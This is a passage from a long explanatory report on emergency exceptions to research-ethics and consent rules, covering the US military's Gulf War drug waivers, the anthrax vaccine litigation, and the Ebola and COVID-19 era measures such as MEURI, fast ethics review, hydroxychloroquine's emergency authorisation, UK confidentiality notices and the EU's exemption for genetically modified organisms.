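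The difference probably had more to do with publicity than with medical risk. Giving prisoners a venereal disease could have caused a scandal, whereas a vaccine trial in an orphanage sounded like ordinary public health work. Because the committee had no general rule on consent, researchers had no exception to invoke and nobody in particular to inform, and there was no rule to reinstate when the war ended.

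### Whether wartime habits outlived the war

The historian David Rothman argued in *Strangers at the Bedside* (1991) that the Second World War had lasting effects on American medical research. Before the war, in his account, most American experiments on people were small and often aimed to help the patient. The war made them large, organised and openly utilitarian, with researchers using some people for the benefit of others. After the war, government money for research kept growing and researchers kept their wartime attitude, now in a war on disease. In 1966 the anaesthetist Henry Beecher published 22 examples of unethical studies by respectable researchers, and the US Public Health Service began to require committee review of the research it funded.

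Other historians have found similar conduct before the war. Susan Lederer's *Subjected to Science* (1995) describes decades of experiments on orphans, prisoners and hospital patients. The Wikipedia article *Unethical human experimentation in the United States* cites a review that found more than 40 reports from the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries of doctors deliberately infecting people with gonorrhoea, including sick children. It also describes US Army doctors in the Philippines who infected five prisoners with plague and induced beriberi, a vitamin deficiency disease, in 29 others, four of whom died.

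These cases make it unlikely that the war created the practice. They weaken Rothman's point about scale less, since no earlier body had paid for hundreds of projects at once. It is also unclear how much of the later misconduct came from wartime habits and how much from the growth of medical research, which would have produced more bad studies even if attitudes had stayed the same. In either case, nobody had declared a wartime exception, so there was no occasion to formally end it.

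In 1931 Germany's interior ministry issued guidelines that required consent to experiments, forbade researchers to exploit poverty, and banned experiments that endangered children. The guidelines apparently stayed formally in force until 1945. Doctors in the concentration camps ignored them, and no one had to draft an exception because the government that might have penalized the breach was running the camps.

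The judges at Nuremberg set out ten principles for research on people, now known as the Nuremberg Code, and the first makes voluntary consent essential. In February 1953 the US defense secretary, Charles Wilson, adopted all ten as official guidance for the armed forces, according to Kelly. His memorandum remained classified for about two decades, so many of the researchers it covered may never have read it.

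### How the military got its waiver

By 1990 US law required consent for any drug that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, had not approved. Doctors could go without consent if they judged it "not feasible" or against the patient's best interests. But the FDA's regulations recognised only one situation in which consent was not feasible: an emergency in which a patient might die and could not communicate, there was no time to reach a relative or other representative, and no approved treatment was as likely to work. Opening a later congressional hearing, Representative Christopher Shays said that before the Gulf War there had been "no sanctioned military exception".

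After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Pentagon expected American troops to face chemical and biological weapons. It wanted to protect them with two products that the FDA had not approved for that use. The first, pyridostigmine bromide, is a tablet that soldiers take before an attack to make the antidotes to soman, a nerve gas, work better. The second, botulinum toxoid, is a vaccine against the toxin that causes botulism.

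*The History of the Interim Rule*, a chapter of a RAND study, reconstructs the negotiations. The Pentagon decided to do nothing without the FDA's agreement, although it could have issued its own rules by arguing that Congress never meant the drug laws to cover weapons defence. At a meeting on 30 August, the FDA suggested that it could treat drugs sent overseas as exports, for which its rules did not require consent. This would have been quick but would not have covered troops vaccinated before leaving the United States, so the FDA also began drafting a new rule. Someone at the meeting asked who would decide if the two agencies disagreed about a product, but nobody settled the question.

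On 30 October Enrique Mendez, the assistant secretary of defense for health affairs, formally asked for the change. He accepted consent in peacetime but said that "military combat is different". If nerve gas threatened a unit, he argued, a soldier who refused protection might die, endanger others and put the mission at risk. The army could not excuse that soldier from combat, and sending the soldier in unprotected would be wrong. Mendez also proposed limits, including a separate request for each drug, approval by an ethics committee, a time limit, and a decision by the FDA, which was outside the chain of command.

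The FDA adopted these limits in *Informed Consent for Human Drugs and Biologics* (1990), an interim rule that took effect on 21 December. Citing the urgency of the military build-up, the FDA asked for public comments only after the rule was in force. A week after the rule took effect, Mendez requested waivers for the two products. The FDA's commissioner, David Kessler, signed both on 8 January 1991, nine days before the air war began.

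The new rule changed what "not feasible" meant. Most people would understand the phrase to mean that asking for consent was impossible. Officers could easily ask soldiers who had been waiting in Saudi Arabia for weeks. The military's difficulty was that the soldiers might say no. Under the rule, consent counted as infeasible if combat, or the threat of it, required a whole group to have a treatment "without regard to any individual's personal preference". The FDA also had to find that withholding the drug would be against the soldiers' interests and that no satisfactory alternative existed. These are real conditions, but they concern whether the drug is a good idea, not whether soldiers can be asked.

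The Pentagon relied on interpretation a second time. A 1972 law barred it from paying for research on people without their consent or, in some cases, a representative's. Pentagon lawyers concluded that the plan was treatment, not research, even though the FDA classed both products as investigational. That reading was reasonable, since nobody was running a controlled trial, and it meant the Pentagon did not have to ask Congress for an exception.

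The ethics review did little to restrain the military, which could take a proposal to a second committee if the first objected. The rule required approval by a "duly constituted" committee but did not require any members from outside the military. In October 1990 an army committee recommended giving the botulinum vaccine only with consent. A different military committee then approved its use without consent. The FDA learned of the first committee's recommendation only after the war, and wrote in 1999 that it was unclear whether the second committee had known about it.

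### Doe v. Sullivan

An anonymous soldier and his wife sued to stop the waivers. Public Citizen, the advocacy group that represented them, dates the suit to 11 January 1991. They argued that "not feasible" meant impossible, that using unapproved drugs was research whatever the Pentagon called it, and that forcing the drugs on soldiers violated their constitutional right to due process.

The district judge dismissed the case on 31 January, during the war. In *Doe v. Sullivan*, Harris (1991) held that the choice of drugs was a military decision that courts were poorly equipped to review. Harris would have ruled for the government even if the court could review the decision, because he considered the FDA's reading of "not feasible" permissible and the purpose of giving the drugs "military, not scientific".

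In July 1991, the D.C. Circuit appeals court reached the same result for different reasons in *Doe v. Sullivan*. Judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg's majority opinion held that courts could review the rule because the FDA is a civilian agency and the question was whether the law authorized its action. The majority then decided that it did. Judge Clarence Thomas dissented, arguing that the case was moot because the fighting and the waivers had ended. The majority answered that the rule was still in place and the government had no plans to withdraw it.

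The soldier lost, but the reviewing court's reasoning was useful to anyone who might challenge a later waiver. It reasoned that if a court refuses to examine an emergency measure during the emergency and then calls the case moot afterwards, it will never examine one. The same court was at first more deferential in Anthropic's case against the Pentagon, but it eventually ruled on the merits.

### What happened in the Gulf

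More than 250,000 American service members took pyridostigmine bromide. They received packs of 21 tablets and were to take one every eight hours, with unit commanders deciding when to start and stop. The daily dose was 10 to 15 percent of what doctors typically gave for myasthenia gravis, a muscle disease. In the army's XVIII Airborne Corps, about half of 41,650 soldiers reported side effects, mostly tolerable, such as stomach trouble. The tablets led to 483 visits to clinics or aid stations.

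The Pentagon used far less of the botulinum vaccine, about 8,000 doses according to *The History of the Interim Rule*. The FDA later found that the doses reported as used and returned did not add up to the number shipped. The Pentagon explained that it had kept no records of the vaccine it destroyed.

Kessler had agreed to waive consent for pyridostigmine largely because the Pentagon promised to give every soldier an information sheet on the drug's risks and benefits, but the Pentagon failed to do so. The FDA's *Letter from Department of Health and Human Services to Edward D. Martin* (1997) reports that 47 percent of respondents to the Pentagon's own survey said the information they received was inadequate. The FDA concluded that this lack of information led at least some soldiers to take the wrong amount or ignore the order to take the tablets.

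The sheet itself may have been flawed. The FDA made the Pentagon state that the evidence of benefit came from animals, but Public Citizen argued that the sheet was still misleading because it omitted that the tablets might make the antidotes less effective against other nerve gases, such as sarin. Public Citizen was a party to the lawsuit, so it was not a neutral source, but a soldier with a choice would have wanted to know about the dispute.

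Consent requires telling people what they are taking and letting them refuse it. The waiver was supposed to remove only the right to refuse. In practice, many soldiers were also not told what they were taking, and the order to take the tablets was hard to enforce because soldiers held the packets themselves.

Commanders in the Gulf decided to make the botulinum vaccine voluntary, apparently without telling the Pentagon until the fighting had stopped. Robert Belihar, the chief surgeon in the theatre, later said that there was too little vaccine for everyone at risk, so it seemed reasonable to let people choose. The Pentagon added that commanders were worried about rumours set off by press reports of "experimental vaccines".

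In December the Pentagon had told the FDA that the threat required vaccination whatever soldiers preferred, but within weeks its own commanders were letting soldiers decline, which undercuts the original request. The FDA later concluded that the conditions for a waiver no longer held, so the military should have obtained formal consent. The Pentagon could produce a sample consent form but no signed ones. Some soldiers may therefore have been vaccinated without either a valid waiver or a proper choice, and veterans testified that not everyone had received information about the vaccine.

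Records were poor. The protocol required medics to enter each dose of the botulinum vaccine in the soldier's permanent record, but the army treated the list of vaccinated units as secret because it might have revealed how commanders planned to use those units. After the war, the army sent questionnaires about pyridostigmine's side effects to 42 hospital units. Only 23 replied, and most of those misread a question and counted their own medical staff instead of all the troops they cared for. When veterans began to report unexplained illnesses, and some researchers suspected the pyridostigmine tablets, nobody could reliably establish who had taken what.

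In 1996, President Clinton's advisory committee on Gulf War illnesses found that the two agencies had deliberated carefully before granting the waivers, but it criticised almost everything that followed. The problems arose partly because writing the rule took three months, which left about a week between the waivers and the war to distribute information to hundreds of thousands of people. A rule drafted in peacetime would have given the army time to print the information sheets and train the medics.

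But haste cannot explain the later failures in Bosnia. In 1996 the army offered troops there an unapproved vaccine against tick-borne encephalitis. This time it sought their consent, and Clinton's committee commended it for that. But when government auditors checked the permanent records of 588 recipients, they found no entry for the vaccine in 141 of them. A briefing for troops had also called the vaccine "very safe and very effective", though doctors may not describe a product that way while it is still being tested. After inspecting the programme, the FDA told the Pentagon that it lacked confidence in the department's ability to meet its obligations for such products.

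### Moving the decision to the president

The two waivers ended on time. Each was due to expire after a year or when the military operation ended, whichever came first, and in mid-March 1991 Mendez told the FDA that they were no longer needed. But the interim rule that allowed them lasted almost nine years, and Clinton's committee criticised the FDA for leaving it in place for so long without a proper review. When the FDA asked for comments in 1997, it received 134, of which 119 were in favour of revoking the rule. Only two, including one from the Pentagon, were in favour of keeping it as it was.

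Congress acted first, and from October 1998 only the president could waive consent for giving an investigational drug to troops in a particular military operation, and only if the defense secretary personally requested it. The president had to find in writing that getting consent was not feasible, was against the service member's interests, or was not in the interests of national security. In September 1999 Clinton issued Executive Order 13139, which set out the procedure. The following week the FDA replaced its old rule with *Human Drugs and Biologics; Determination That Informed Consent Is NOT Feasible* (1999).

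Most of the new rule's eighteen criteria respond to a specific failure in the Gulf:

- The ethics committee must include at least three people who do not work for the federal government, and the defense secretary must receive the minutes of its meetings.
- The Pentagon must show that it can track the drug from the supplier to each recipient, record every dose, and follow up the effects on health.
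- Each service member must receive a written information sheet before the first dose.
- The Pentagon must be working towards normal approval of the drug, with a timetable, so that it won't need another waiver.

The executive order adds a review by officials who did not request the waiver. The FDA commissioner certifies whether the request adequately addresses the criteria, and the president's national security and science advisers give a joint opinion. After a waiver, the Pentagon's inspector general and the FDA monitor how the military uses the drug. The defense secretary must notify senior members of the congressional defense committees and publish a notice as soon as secrecy allows.

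If certifying all the criteria would significantly impair a mission, the order also allows the secretary to explain which ones the Pentagon has not met and request a waiver purely on grounds of national security. In 2004 Congress made national security the only ground for a waiver. The amendment, recorded in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, also removed the president's legal duty to apply the FDA's criteria. That duty had covered only the two grounds that Congress deleted. Hunnicutt's *The Intersection of FDA Regulations and DoW Operations* (2026) gives the same wording as current law in August 2026.

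| | 1990 rule | 1998–99 reform | Since 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asks and who decides | An assistant defense secretary asks; the FDA commissioner decides | The defense secretary asks; the president decides | Same as 1998–99 |
| Main condition | Consent is not feasible, and withholding the drug is against soldiers' interests | Consent is not feasible, is against the member's interests, or is not in the interests of national security | Consent is not in the interests of national security |
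| Who must hear of it | FDA receives data on use; soldiers were to receive information as a condition of the pyridostigmine waiver | Each recipient, senior members of the defence committees, and the public when secrecy allows | Same as 1998–99 |
| What ends it | One year or the end of the operation | One year or the end of the operation; renewal needs a full new request | Same, but the statute sets no time limit |

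The executive order is still in place, and it commits the president to "consider" the FDA's criteria even in a national security case. But a president can amend the order without Congress, so the strictest parts of the reform, including the automatic expiry, depend largely on the person they are meant to restrain. The requirements for written notice to each service member, accurate medical records and notice to Congress are harder to remove because they are in the statute.

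The choice of the president is also debatable. The 1990 procedure gave the decision to a civilian regulator that knew about drugs and was not running the war. The president is the commander in chief and has strong reasons to side with the military. The reform did make it politically harder to deny soldiers a choice, because a president who signs the paper will have to defend it in public, while an assistant secretary's letter attracts little attention.

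No president appears to have used the power, seemingly because of that burden. DVIDS's *White House Sets Rules for Use of Investigational Drugs* reported a defence official's statement in 1999 that taking investigational drugs would be voluntary for troops in most cases. Even the emergency-authorised COVID-19 vaccines were still voluntary for troops when the Congressional Research Service (2021) described the policy. A waiver could in theory be secret, since the public notice can be delayed for as long as secrecy requires, but senior members of Congress would have to know about it.

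### The anthrax vaccine

Governments that found the formal escape clause in trade agreements too burdensome used other measures instead, and the Pentagon did something similar with its anthrax vaccine.

In the Gulf War the military gave about 150,000 troops an anthrax vaccine. It did not ask for a waiver, because the FDA had licensed the vaccine in 1970. In 1998 the Pentagon began requiring it throughout the armed forces. Hundreds refused, and some faced courts martial.

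Their legal argument depended on how soldiers would catch anthrax. An enemy would probably spray it into the air for troops to inhale, but the main trial behind the vaccine's licence had studied mill workers, who mostly caught it through the skin. The trial included too few inhalation cases to show that the vaccine prevented them. In 1996 the manufacturer had taken steps to add inhalation anthrax to the licence, which suggested that the existing licence did not clearly cover it. If so, the vaccine was unapproved for the Pentagon's intended use. The 1998 law would then require either each soldier's consent or the president's signature, and the Pentagon had neither.

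Six anonymous plaintiffs made this argument in *Doe v. Rumsfeld*. On 22 December 2003 Judge Emmet Sullivan of the federal district court in Washington agreed with them and temporarily barred compulsory vaccination without consent or a presidential waiver. Eight days later the FDA announced that the vaccine was effective against anthrax however a person caught it. In January Sullivan lifted the order for almost everyone. But in October 2004 he found that the FDA had not given the public a proper chance to comment, so he overturned its decision and stopped the compulsory programme again.

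The president could have ended the dispute with a waiver, but the Pentagon used a newer law. In November 2003 Congress had created the emergency use authorisation, which lets the FDA release an unapproved product during an actual or potential emergency. The standard of proof is lower than for approval: it must be reasonable to believe that the product may be effective, its benefits must outweigh its risks, and there must be no adequate approved alternative. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Whether Section 564 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act Prohibits Entities* (2021) explains that the FDA must also impose conditions designed to ensure that recipients learn they can refuse the product. For troops, only the president can waive that condition, and only for national security reasons.

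In December 2004 the Pentagon declared a significant potential for a military emergency involving anthrax. The FDA issued its first emergency use authorisation on 27 January 2005. Troops could refuse the vaccine, and the military could not punish them for refusing. Sullivan then amended his order to let the voluntary programme go ahead.

Only about half of those offered the vaccine reportedly accepted it. The Pentagon could reasonably see this as support for Mendez's 1990 argument that a commander who relies on consent will send some soldiers into danger unprotected. But the refusals also reflected years of distrust, which the record-keeping failures in the Gulf and Bosnia had done nothing to reduce. No anthrax attack on troops followed, so it never became clear how much harm the refusals could have caused.

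The authorisation expired in January 2006. By then the FDA had taken public comments and again declared the vaccine effective against inhaled anthrax, this time in a decision that survived in court. In October 2006 the Pentagon announced that vaccination would again be compulsory for troops in high-risk areas. Troops had been able to refuse the vaccine under the emergency authorisation, but they lost that right when the ordinary rules returned, because soldiers have no right to refuse an approved vaccine.

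## Research ethics review during Ebola and COVID-19

The US military's Gulf War waivers took away soldiers' right to refuse an unapproved drug. Governments were in a similar hurry when Ebola spread through West Africa in 2014 and COVID-19 spread worldwide in 2020, but they mostly kept consent and ethics review and tried to save time in other ways.

People often describe three different measures as relaxing the ethics rules. Suppose a hospital has an antibody that has protected monkeys but is untested in people.

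- The government could let researchers start a trial without asking an ethics committee, which would suspend review.
- The committee could meet on a Sunday and decide in two days instead of three months. This speeds review up and leaves the rule in force.
- A doctor could give the antibody to a dying patient in the hope of saving them, with no trial at all. Research rules might then not apply, because the doctor's aim is treatment.

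No country appears to have suspended ethics review outright during either epidemic, although nobody seems to have checked every country. The World Health Organization's own committee reviewed 24 new Ebola protocols and 22 amendments between August 2014 and April 2016, according to *Ethics review of studies during public health emergencies*. *A snapshot of U.S. IRB review of COVID-19 research* (Taylor, Serpico et al., 2021) examined how American committees adapted while most of their staff worked from home. More than half the participants in an international survey, *Research ethics review during the COVID-19 pandemic*, said they were receiving more protocols than before. Governments did suspend some related rules, on patient confidentiality in Britain and genetic modification in the European Union.

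### Ebola drugs outside trials

In August 2014, doctors in West Africa had no proven treatment for Ebola. Several drugs and vaccines had worked in animals, but most had never gone through human trials. On 11 August, the World Health Organization (WHO) held a three-hour teleconference with twelve advisers and asked whether doctors could ethically use these products. WHO's *Ethical considerations for use of unregistered interventions for Ebola viral disease* (2014) reports that the advisers unanimously agreed they could, under certain conditions.

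A product had to have been shown to be safe and effective in animals, particularly in other primates. Patients had to know how uncertain the benefit was, and they made the final choice unless they were too ill, in which case their family or community decided. Doctors had a moral duty to collect and share their results. Emergency use also "should not preclude or delay" proper trials. This mattered because Ebola rarely occurs outside outbreaks, so researchers who miss one have to wait for the next.

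The panel's list of conditions did not include approval by an ethics committee. WHO added this requirement to the framework it based on the panel's advice, monitored emergency use of unregistered and experimental interventions (MEURI). *Emergency use of unproven clinical interventions outside clinical trials* (Mastroleo, Upshur and colleagues, 2022) sets out WHO's updated version of the framework, which has twelve conditions.

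| Group | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Justification | A competent authority has declared a public health emergency |
| | No proven treatment exists, or the existing ones are unsatisfactory |
| | Researchers cannot start a study immediately |
| | Laboratory or animal data, at least, support the treatment, and its likely benefits outweigh its risks |
| | Using it does not delay research or draw resources from effective care |
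| Oversight | The national authority and an ethics committee approve |
| | Those in charge minimise the risks to patients and others |
| | They plan how patients will move into research or ordinary care |
| | They share out scarce supplies fairly |
| Consent | Each patient, or a representative, gives informed consent |
| | Authorities involve the community and do not oversell the treatment |
| Evidence | Those in charge monitor the results, collect data and share them |

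MEURI is supposed to lead to trials. Doctors may use a treatment under it only for a limited time, and Mastroleo and colleagues forbid using it as a pretext for avoiding a feasible trial, but they set no deadline for starting one. They also accept that other reasons can justify emergency use, such as patients living far from any research centre. Another possible reason is that patients do not want to join a trial, though the guidance calls this "particularly controversial".

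MEURI is stricter on consent than the Pentagon's 1990 rule. Health workers may adapt the paperwork, for example by recording spoken consent, but they may never waive consent.

### How often emergency use led to a trial

Nobody appears to have counted how often emergency use of unproven treatments has led to a randomised trial. The clearest success is in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. *Public health round-up* (2018) reports that an ethics committee there approved five experimental Ebola drugs on 4 June 2018 under MEURI, the WHO's framework for such emergency use. In a later outbreak in the east of the country, about 160 patients received emergency treatment before a randomised trial began on 26 November 2018 (*Public health round-up*, 2019).

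The trial, known as PALM, randomly assigned 681 patients to one of four drugs. *Filovirus Neutralising Antibodies* reports that about half of the patients given ZMapp and half of those given remdesivir died, compared with 33.5 percent on REGN-EB3 and 35.1 percent on mAb114, a difference of about 15 deaths per 100 patients. All four drugs had been on the committee's list in June, when doctors had no good way of choosing between them. US regulators later approved REGN-EB3 and mAb114, and *The Evolution of Medical Countermeasures for Ebola Virus Disease* describes how they became standard care.

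The West African epidemic produced far less evidence. Almost 30,000 people caught Ebola, according to *Ethical Dimensions of Public Health Actions and Policies*. But *Effects of therapies for Ebola virus disease* found only two randomised trials of treatments, PALM and one from the West African epidemic. The West African trial had 72 patients, about one for every 400 cases.

Even striking results are hard to interpret without random assignment. In Rwanda's 2024 outbreak of Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola, doctors gave remdesivir to 52 patients and 6 percent of them died, whereas most untreated patients did. *Achievements and Challenges in Therapy and Vaccines Development of Viral Hemorrhagic Fevers* warns that other differences between the two groups may explain the gap.

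An Ebola outbreak in Congo in 2020 shows how this can happen. Two of the 32 patients who received one of the two approved antibodies died, compared with 53 of the 98 who did not. But 52 of those 98 never reached a treatment centre at all. Some people presumably died before anyone could treat them, which makes the drugs look better than they are. (In this case PALM had already shown that the drugs worked.)

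### Whether MEURI is research by another name

*If it walks like a duck* (2024), an article in the Journal of Medical Ethics, argues that MEURI is research rather than a middle ground between research and care. According to a companion post for the BMJ, such labels can change which laws and ethical frameworks apply. The Pentagon relied on this effect in 1990, when its lawyers classed unapproved drugs as treatment.

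The label may matter less than usual for MEURI, since the framework already requires committee review, consent and data collection. It does not require a comparison group, and without one doctors may never learn whether the treatment works.

There is also an argument for putting treatment first. According to *Reconfiguring Social Value in Health Research Through the Lens of Liminality*, a community in a disaster may care much more about the chance of a cure than about rigorous evidence, and may find placebo trials unacceptable. The PALM trial largely avoided this problem by giving every patient one of four experimental drugs.

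During COVID-19, many doctors ignored MEURI. Mastroleo and colleagues write that unproven treatments spread rapidly and often failed to meet its conditions. Those conditions do exclude some interventions. WHO was willing to accept plasma from recovered patients for monitored emergency use, but not the BCG tuberculosis vaccine, because there was no evidence that it prevented COVID-19 and diverting supplies could have left babies unprotected against tuberculosis. Epidemic Ethics (2022) suggests that compliance was poor partly because few people know the framework and the committees that have to apply it find it complex.

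### How much faster review became

The best measurements come from the Netherlands. IJkema, Janssens and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical review of COVID-19 research in the Netherlands*, compared 28 COVID-19 studies with 443 ordinary studies from the same months of 2019. The median time from a complete submission to a decision fell from 98 days to 10.5. The committees' share of that time fell from 50 days to 8. Researchers took up the rest answering the committees' questions, and they also became much quicker.

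Seven of sixteen committees set up special subcommittees. Members were confined to their homes and could meet online at short notice, even at weekends. Most committees asked for the usual documents but let researchers send the less important ones later, provided the file was complete before approval. They also reviewed COVID-19 studies first, and about a quarter of the committee representatives thought this had delayed other research.

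Other countries' gains were smaller or are harder to measure:

- At one committee in Kyrgyzstan, the median for expedited review fell from 15.5 working days to 9.5, while regular review rose from 9.5 to 11, according to *Decision Letters from a Kyrgyz Research Ethics Committee (2018–2022)*. Before the pandemic, then, its "expedited" reviews had been the slower ones.
- A committee at Ain Shams University in Egypt answered within one to seven days. For riskier studies it had used two reviewers followed by a discussion of the full board, and it switched to three reviewers and an online meeting (*Challenges During Review of COVID-19 Research Proposals* describes the change).
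- Kenyan review was faster than before the pandemic but generally missed its own targets, according to *A scoping review of ethics review processes during public health emergencies*. *Pandemic preparedness and responsiveness of research review committees* describes a Kenyan experiment in which researchers sent one protocol to several committees at once.

Ethics review had also been this fast during Ebola, when WHO's committee averaged six working days for Ebola protocols. The ethics board of Médecins Sans Frontières, however, took more than thirty days from first request to final approval.

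### Whether the fast reviews were any good

Of the 21 Dutch committee representatives whose committees had used a fast track, 19 said the quality of review was the same as usual, but 13 said it was as strict as usual and four said it was less strict. These answers are consistent if the committees mostly dropped formalities. Eight respondents said they had weighed administrative matters differently, and only one said this of ethical matters.

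This is still fairly weak evidence. The respondents were judging their own work, and their interviewers were the chair and the ethicist of ethics committees. The committees' decisions are a little more reassuring. They rejected two of the 28 COVID-19 studies and none of the 443 ordinary ones, so they were not approving everything, though a third of the representatives thought the COVID-19 submissions were worse than usual. A proper test would have independent experts review both sets of protocols again without knowing which had been reviewed quickly. IJkema and colleagues did not attempt that, and concluded only that they had found no evidence of lower quality.

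*A Systematic Review of Ebola Treatment Trials* examined sixteen studies and found that eight appeared to meet all its ethical criteria. The other eight had published too little information to assess at least one criterion, and two of them also raised ethical concerns.

### RECOVERY

Britain's RECOVERY trial is the best-known example of a trial that started very quickly without skipping review. Researchers at the University of Oxford enrolled their first patient in March 2020, nine days after drafting the protocol. An ethics committee and the medicines regulator both approved the trial within those nine days. The researchers also still required consent, asking a representative when a patient was too ill to decide.

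They saved time mainly by keeping the trial simple. It tested existing drugs against usual care in ordinary hospitals, and busy doctors had to fill in only short forms. By June it had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives among patients who needed oxygen or a ventilator, and that hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, did not help. Of the roughly 4,700 patients in the hydroxychloroquine comparison, 27 percent of those assigned the drug died within 28 days, compared with 25 percent of those who received usual care.

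### Hydroxychloroquine in the United States

The United States had meanwhile made the same drug available outside trials. On 28 March 2020 the FDA issued an emergency use authorisation, a procedure it had first used for the anthrax vaccine in 2005. According to the FDA's *Coronavirus (COVID-19) Update* (2020), the authorisation covered hydroxychloroquine and the related drug chloroquine from the national stockpile, for certain hospital patients for whom a trial was unavailable or not feasible.

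The FDA may revoke such an authorisation once a product no longer meets the legal criteria, according to JURIST's *FDA revokes emergency use authorization for 2 medications to treat COVID-19* (2020). The evidence that these drugs met those criteria was thin from the start, consisting mostly of laboratory results and reports on small groups of patients, some of whom seemed to shed less virus after treatment. President Trump had repeatedly promoted both drugs, and critics accused the FDA of putting politics ahead of science, according to The Nation Thailand's *FDA revokes emergency authorization for antimalarial drugs touted by Trump* (2020).

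The authorisation lasted 79 days. On 15 June the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, the government agency that had requested it, asked the FDA to revoke it, and the FDA did so the same day (FDA, 2020). Mezher's *FDA revokes EUA for hydroxychloroquine, chloroquine* (2020) quotes the FDA's explanation that new information, including trial results, had changed the agency's view of the drug's benefits and risks. RECOVERY had announced its result ten days earlier. Healio's *FDA rescinds EUA for hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19 patients* (2020) adds that other researchers had not consistently replicated the finding about viral shedding. The FDA was also concerned about heart problems.

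The exception worked well in one respect. The law set conditions that new evidence could show were no longer met, and the FDA ended the exception quickly and publicly when that evidence arrived. But patients could receive the stockpile drugs only if they were outside a trial, so the authorisation did little to produce the evidence. The United States relied on researchers, many of them in Britain, who had enrolled their patients in trials. If every country had chosen emergency access instead, the authorisation might have lasted much longer.

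After the revocation, American doctors could still prescribe hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19, because it remained an approved malaria drug.

### Britain's confidentiality notices

In March 2020 the British health secretary issued notices that set aside doctors' duty of confidentiality for pandemic purposes. The notices covered public health, planning and research (Mitchell 2021, *COPI notices extended until March 2022*). The health secretary's power to issue them came from 2002 regulations on the control of patient information (COPI), so Britain had a procedure ready, whereas the Pentagon and the FDA spent months writing theirs after Iraq had invaded Kuwait.

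Researchers who want identifiable records without patients' consent normally need approval, and the Confidentiality Advisory Group advises on whether to grant it. The general notice replaced this with a blanket rule. According to the Health Research Authority's *COVID-19 COPI notice extended* (2021), the notice required health organisations, local authorities and government bodies to share data for COVID-19 purposes.

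Each notice had an expiry date, and would lapse unless the health secretary sent another. The first date was 30 September 2020. The government then extended the general notice four times:

| Extension | New expiry date |
|---|---|
| First | 31 March 2021 |
| Second | 30 September 2021 |
| Third | 31 March 2022 |
| Fourth | 30 June 2022 |

A measure meant to last about six months ran for 27. The health secretary had to make a fresh decision at each expiry date, but was also the person who had issued the notice.

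The fourth extension was for only three months, and health officials told organisations to use it to wind down (LMC's *COPI Notices extended for a further three months until 30 June 2022*). Anyone who still needed the data after June had to find another legal basis, for example by obtaining patients' consent or applying to the Confidentiality Advisory Group. Those who found none had to "delete all identifiable information" (*COPI Notice extension*). NHS England's *COPI Notice Exit Guidance* (2022) set out the steps.

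This was probably the most careful return to an ordinary rule in either epidemic. The UK government gave people time to comply, kept an approval route open for work worth continuing, and did not let anyone keep identifiable data just because they had obtained it during the emergency. Its notice to NHS Digital, the national health data body, had also included a request to publish which organisations had received data and why.

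Some sharing of patient data continued after that date. In Wales the notice ran until 30 September, according to NHS R&D Forum's *Covid-19 COPI Notice Extended* (2022). On 29 September the government issued a narrower notice to national health bodies and to English general practices that used two suppliers' record systems. That notice expired on 31 October, and another followed it (UK government's *Coronavirus (COVID-19): notice under Regulation 3(4)* (2022)). Some services also carried on under other laws. Management in Practice reported that existing flows of vaccination data would continue, as would two services that let health staff see patients' records for direct care.

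### The EU's genetic modification rule

Some COVID-19 vaccines contained modified viruses that EU law might class as genetically modified organisms. Before a trial of such a vaccine, the sponsor normally had to assess its environmental risk and obtain consent from a national authority. Countries applied different directives, and some applied two at once, so a sponsor running a trial in several countries could have to submit several different applications.

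The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2020/1043* (2020) lifted this requirement for trials of COVID-19 treatments and vaccines from 18 July 2020. They adopted it without amendment despite some member states' concerns (San Martin and Sideri, 2020), and skipped the eight weeks that national parliaments normally have to examine a proposal.

The suspension was narrow. Trials still needed ordinary authorisation and had to meet the usual ethical requirements. Factories that made the products still had to follow the genetic modification rules, and sponsors had to limit any foreseeable harm to the environment. Although the EU had removed a check at the start of the process, the European Medicines Agency would still assess the environmental impact before a product went on sale. Article 46 of the EU's AI Act similarly lets some systems into use before their formal assessment is finished.

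The regulation applied for as long as WHO declared COVID-19 a pandemic, so nobody had to guess how long the pandemic would last. WHO was a more independent judge than the sponsors would have been, because it had no product waiting for approval. The European Commission could also keep the regulation in force by formally recognising a COVID-19 emergency itself, but no such recognition was in effect when WHO ended its declaration of emergency on 5 May 2023.

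Even so, the exemption took another ten months to end formally. The European Commission had to publish a notice once the conditions no longer held, and its *Notice from the Commission on the fulfilment of the conditions* (2024) appeared on 6 March 2024. Any trial authorised before the notice could continue, and its sponsor could use the results to apply for approval, without ever doing the missing assessment. The wording therefore allowed even a trial authorised after the emergency had ended, but before the notice, to claim the exemption.

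British researchers had to justify keeping their data or delete it, while European sponsors kept everything. The difference is defensible because stopping a trial halfway wastes the contribution of people who have already taken the risk, whereas confidential records can still harm patients if they leak years later.

### What became permanent

Fast review has lasted mainly as a procedure that committees can use again. British ethics committees' standard procedures now include a section on expedited review in situations such as public health emergencies. IJkema and colleagues see the Dutch experience as a gain, and want committees to keep working digitally and separating main issues from side issues in ordinary times. They also want more national coordination, because each Dutch committee had invented its own fast track. But a committee can't prioritize every study, and some of the speed in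 2020 came from other research being on hold.

Ethicists are more divided on treatment outside trials. Mastroleo and colleagues consider MEURI an improvement if people follow it, because the alternative in an emergency is often uncontrolled use. *If it walks like a duck* implies that MEURI makes a special case of treatment that should come under research ethics.

The EU's suspension ended, but the complaint behind it led to a permanent change. Under a reform of medicines law that negotiators agreed in December 2025, sponsors will submit one environmental assessment centrally instead of applying country by country. A committee of the European Medicines Agency will have 45 days to give its opinion. According to A&O Shearman's *Getting ready for the EU Pharma Package Part 2*, the new rules are expected to apply from 2028. The reform keeps the assessment but removes the duplicate applications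 that caused most of the old procedure's delays.

A separate proposal, the Biotech Act, would go further and exempt some experimental gene and cell therapies from the assessment if they pose little or no risk, according to Sidley's *Global Life Sciences Update* (2025). Inf'OGM, which is critical of the proposal, sees it as part of a gradual circumvention of the EU's genetic modification rules that began with the 2020 regulation. The proposed exemption is narrower than the pandemic one because it depends on a product's risk, but it would cover other diseases and have no end date.
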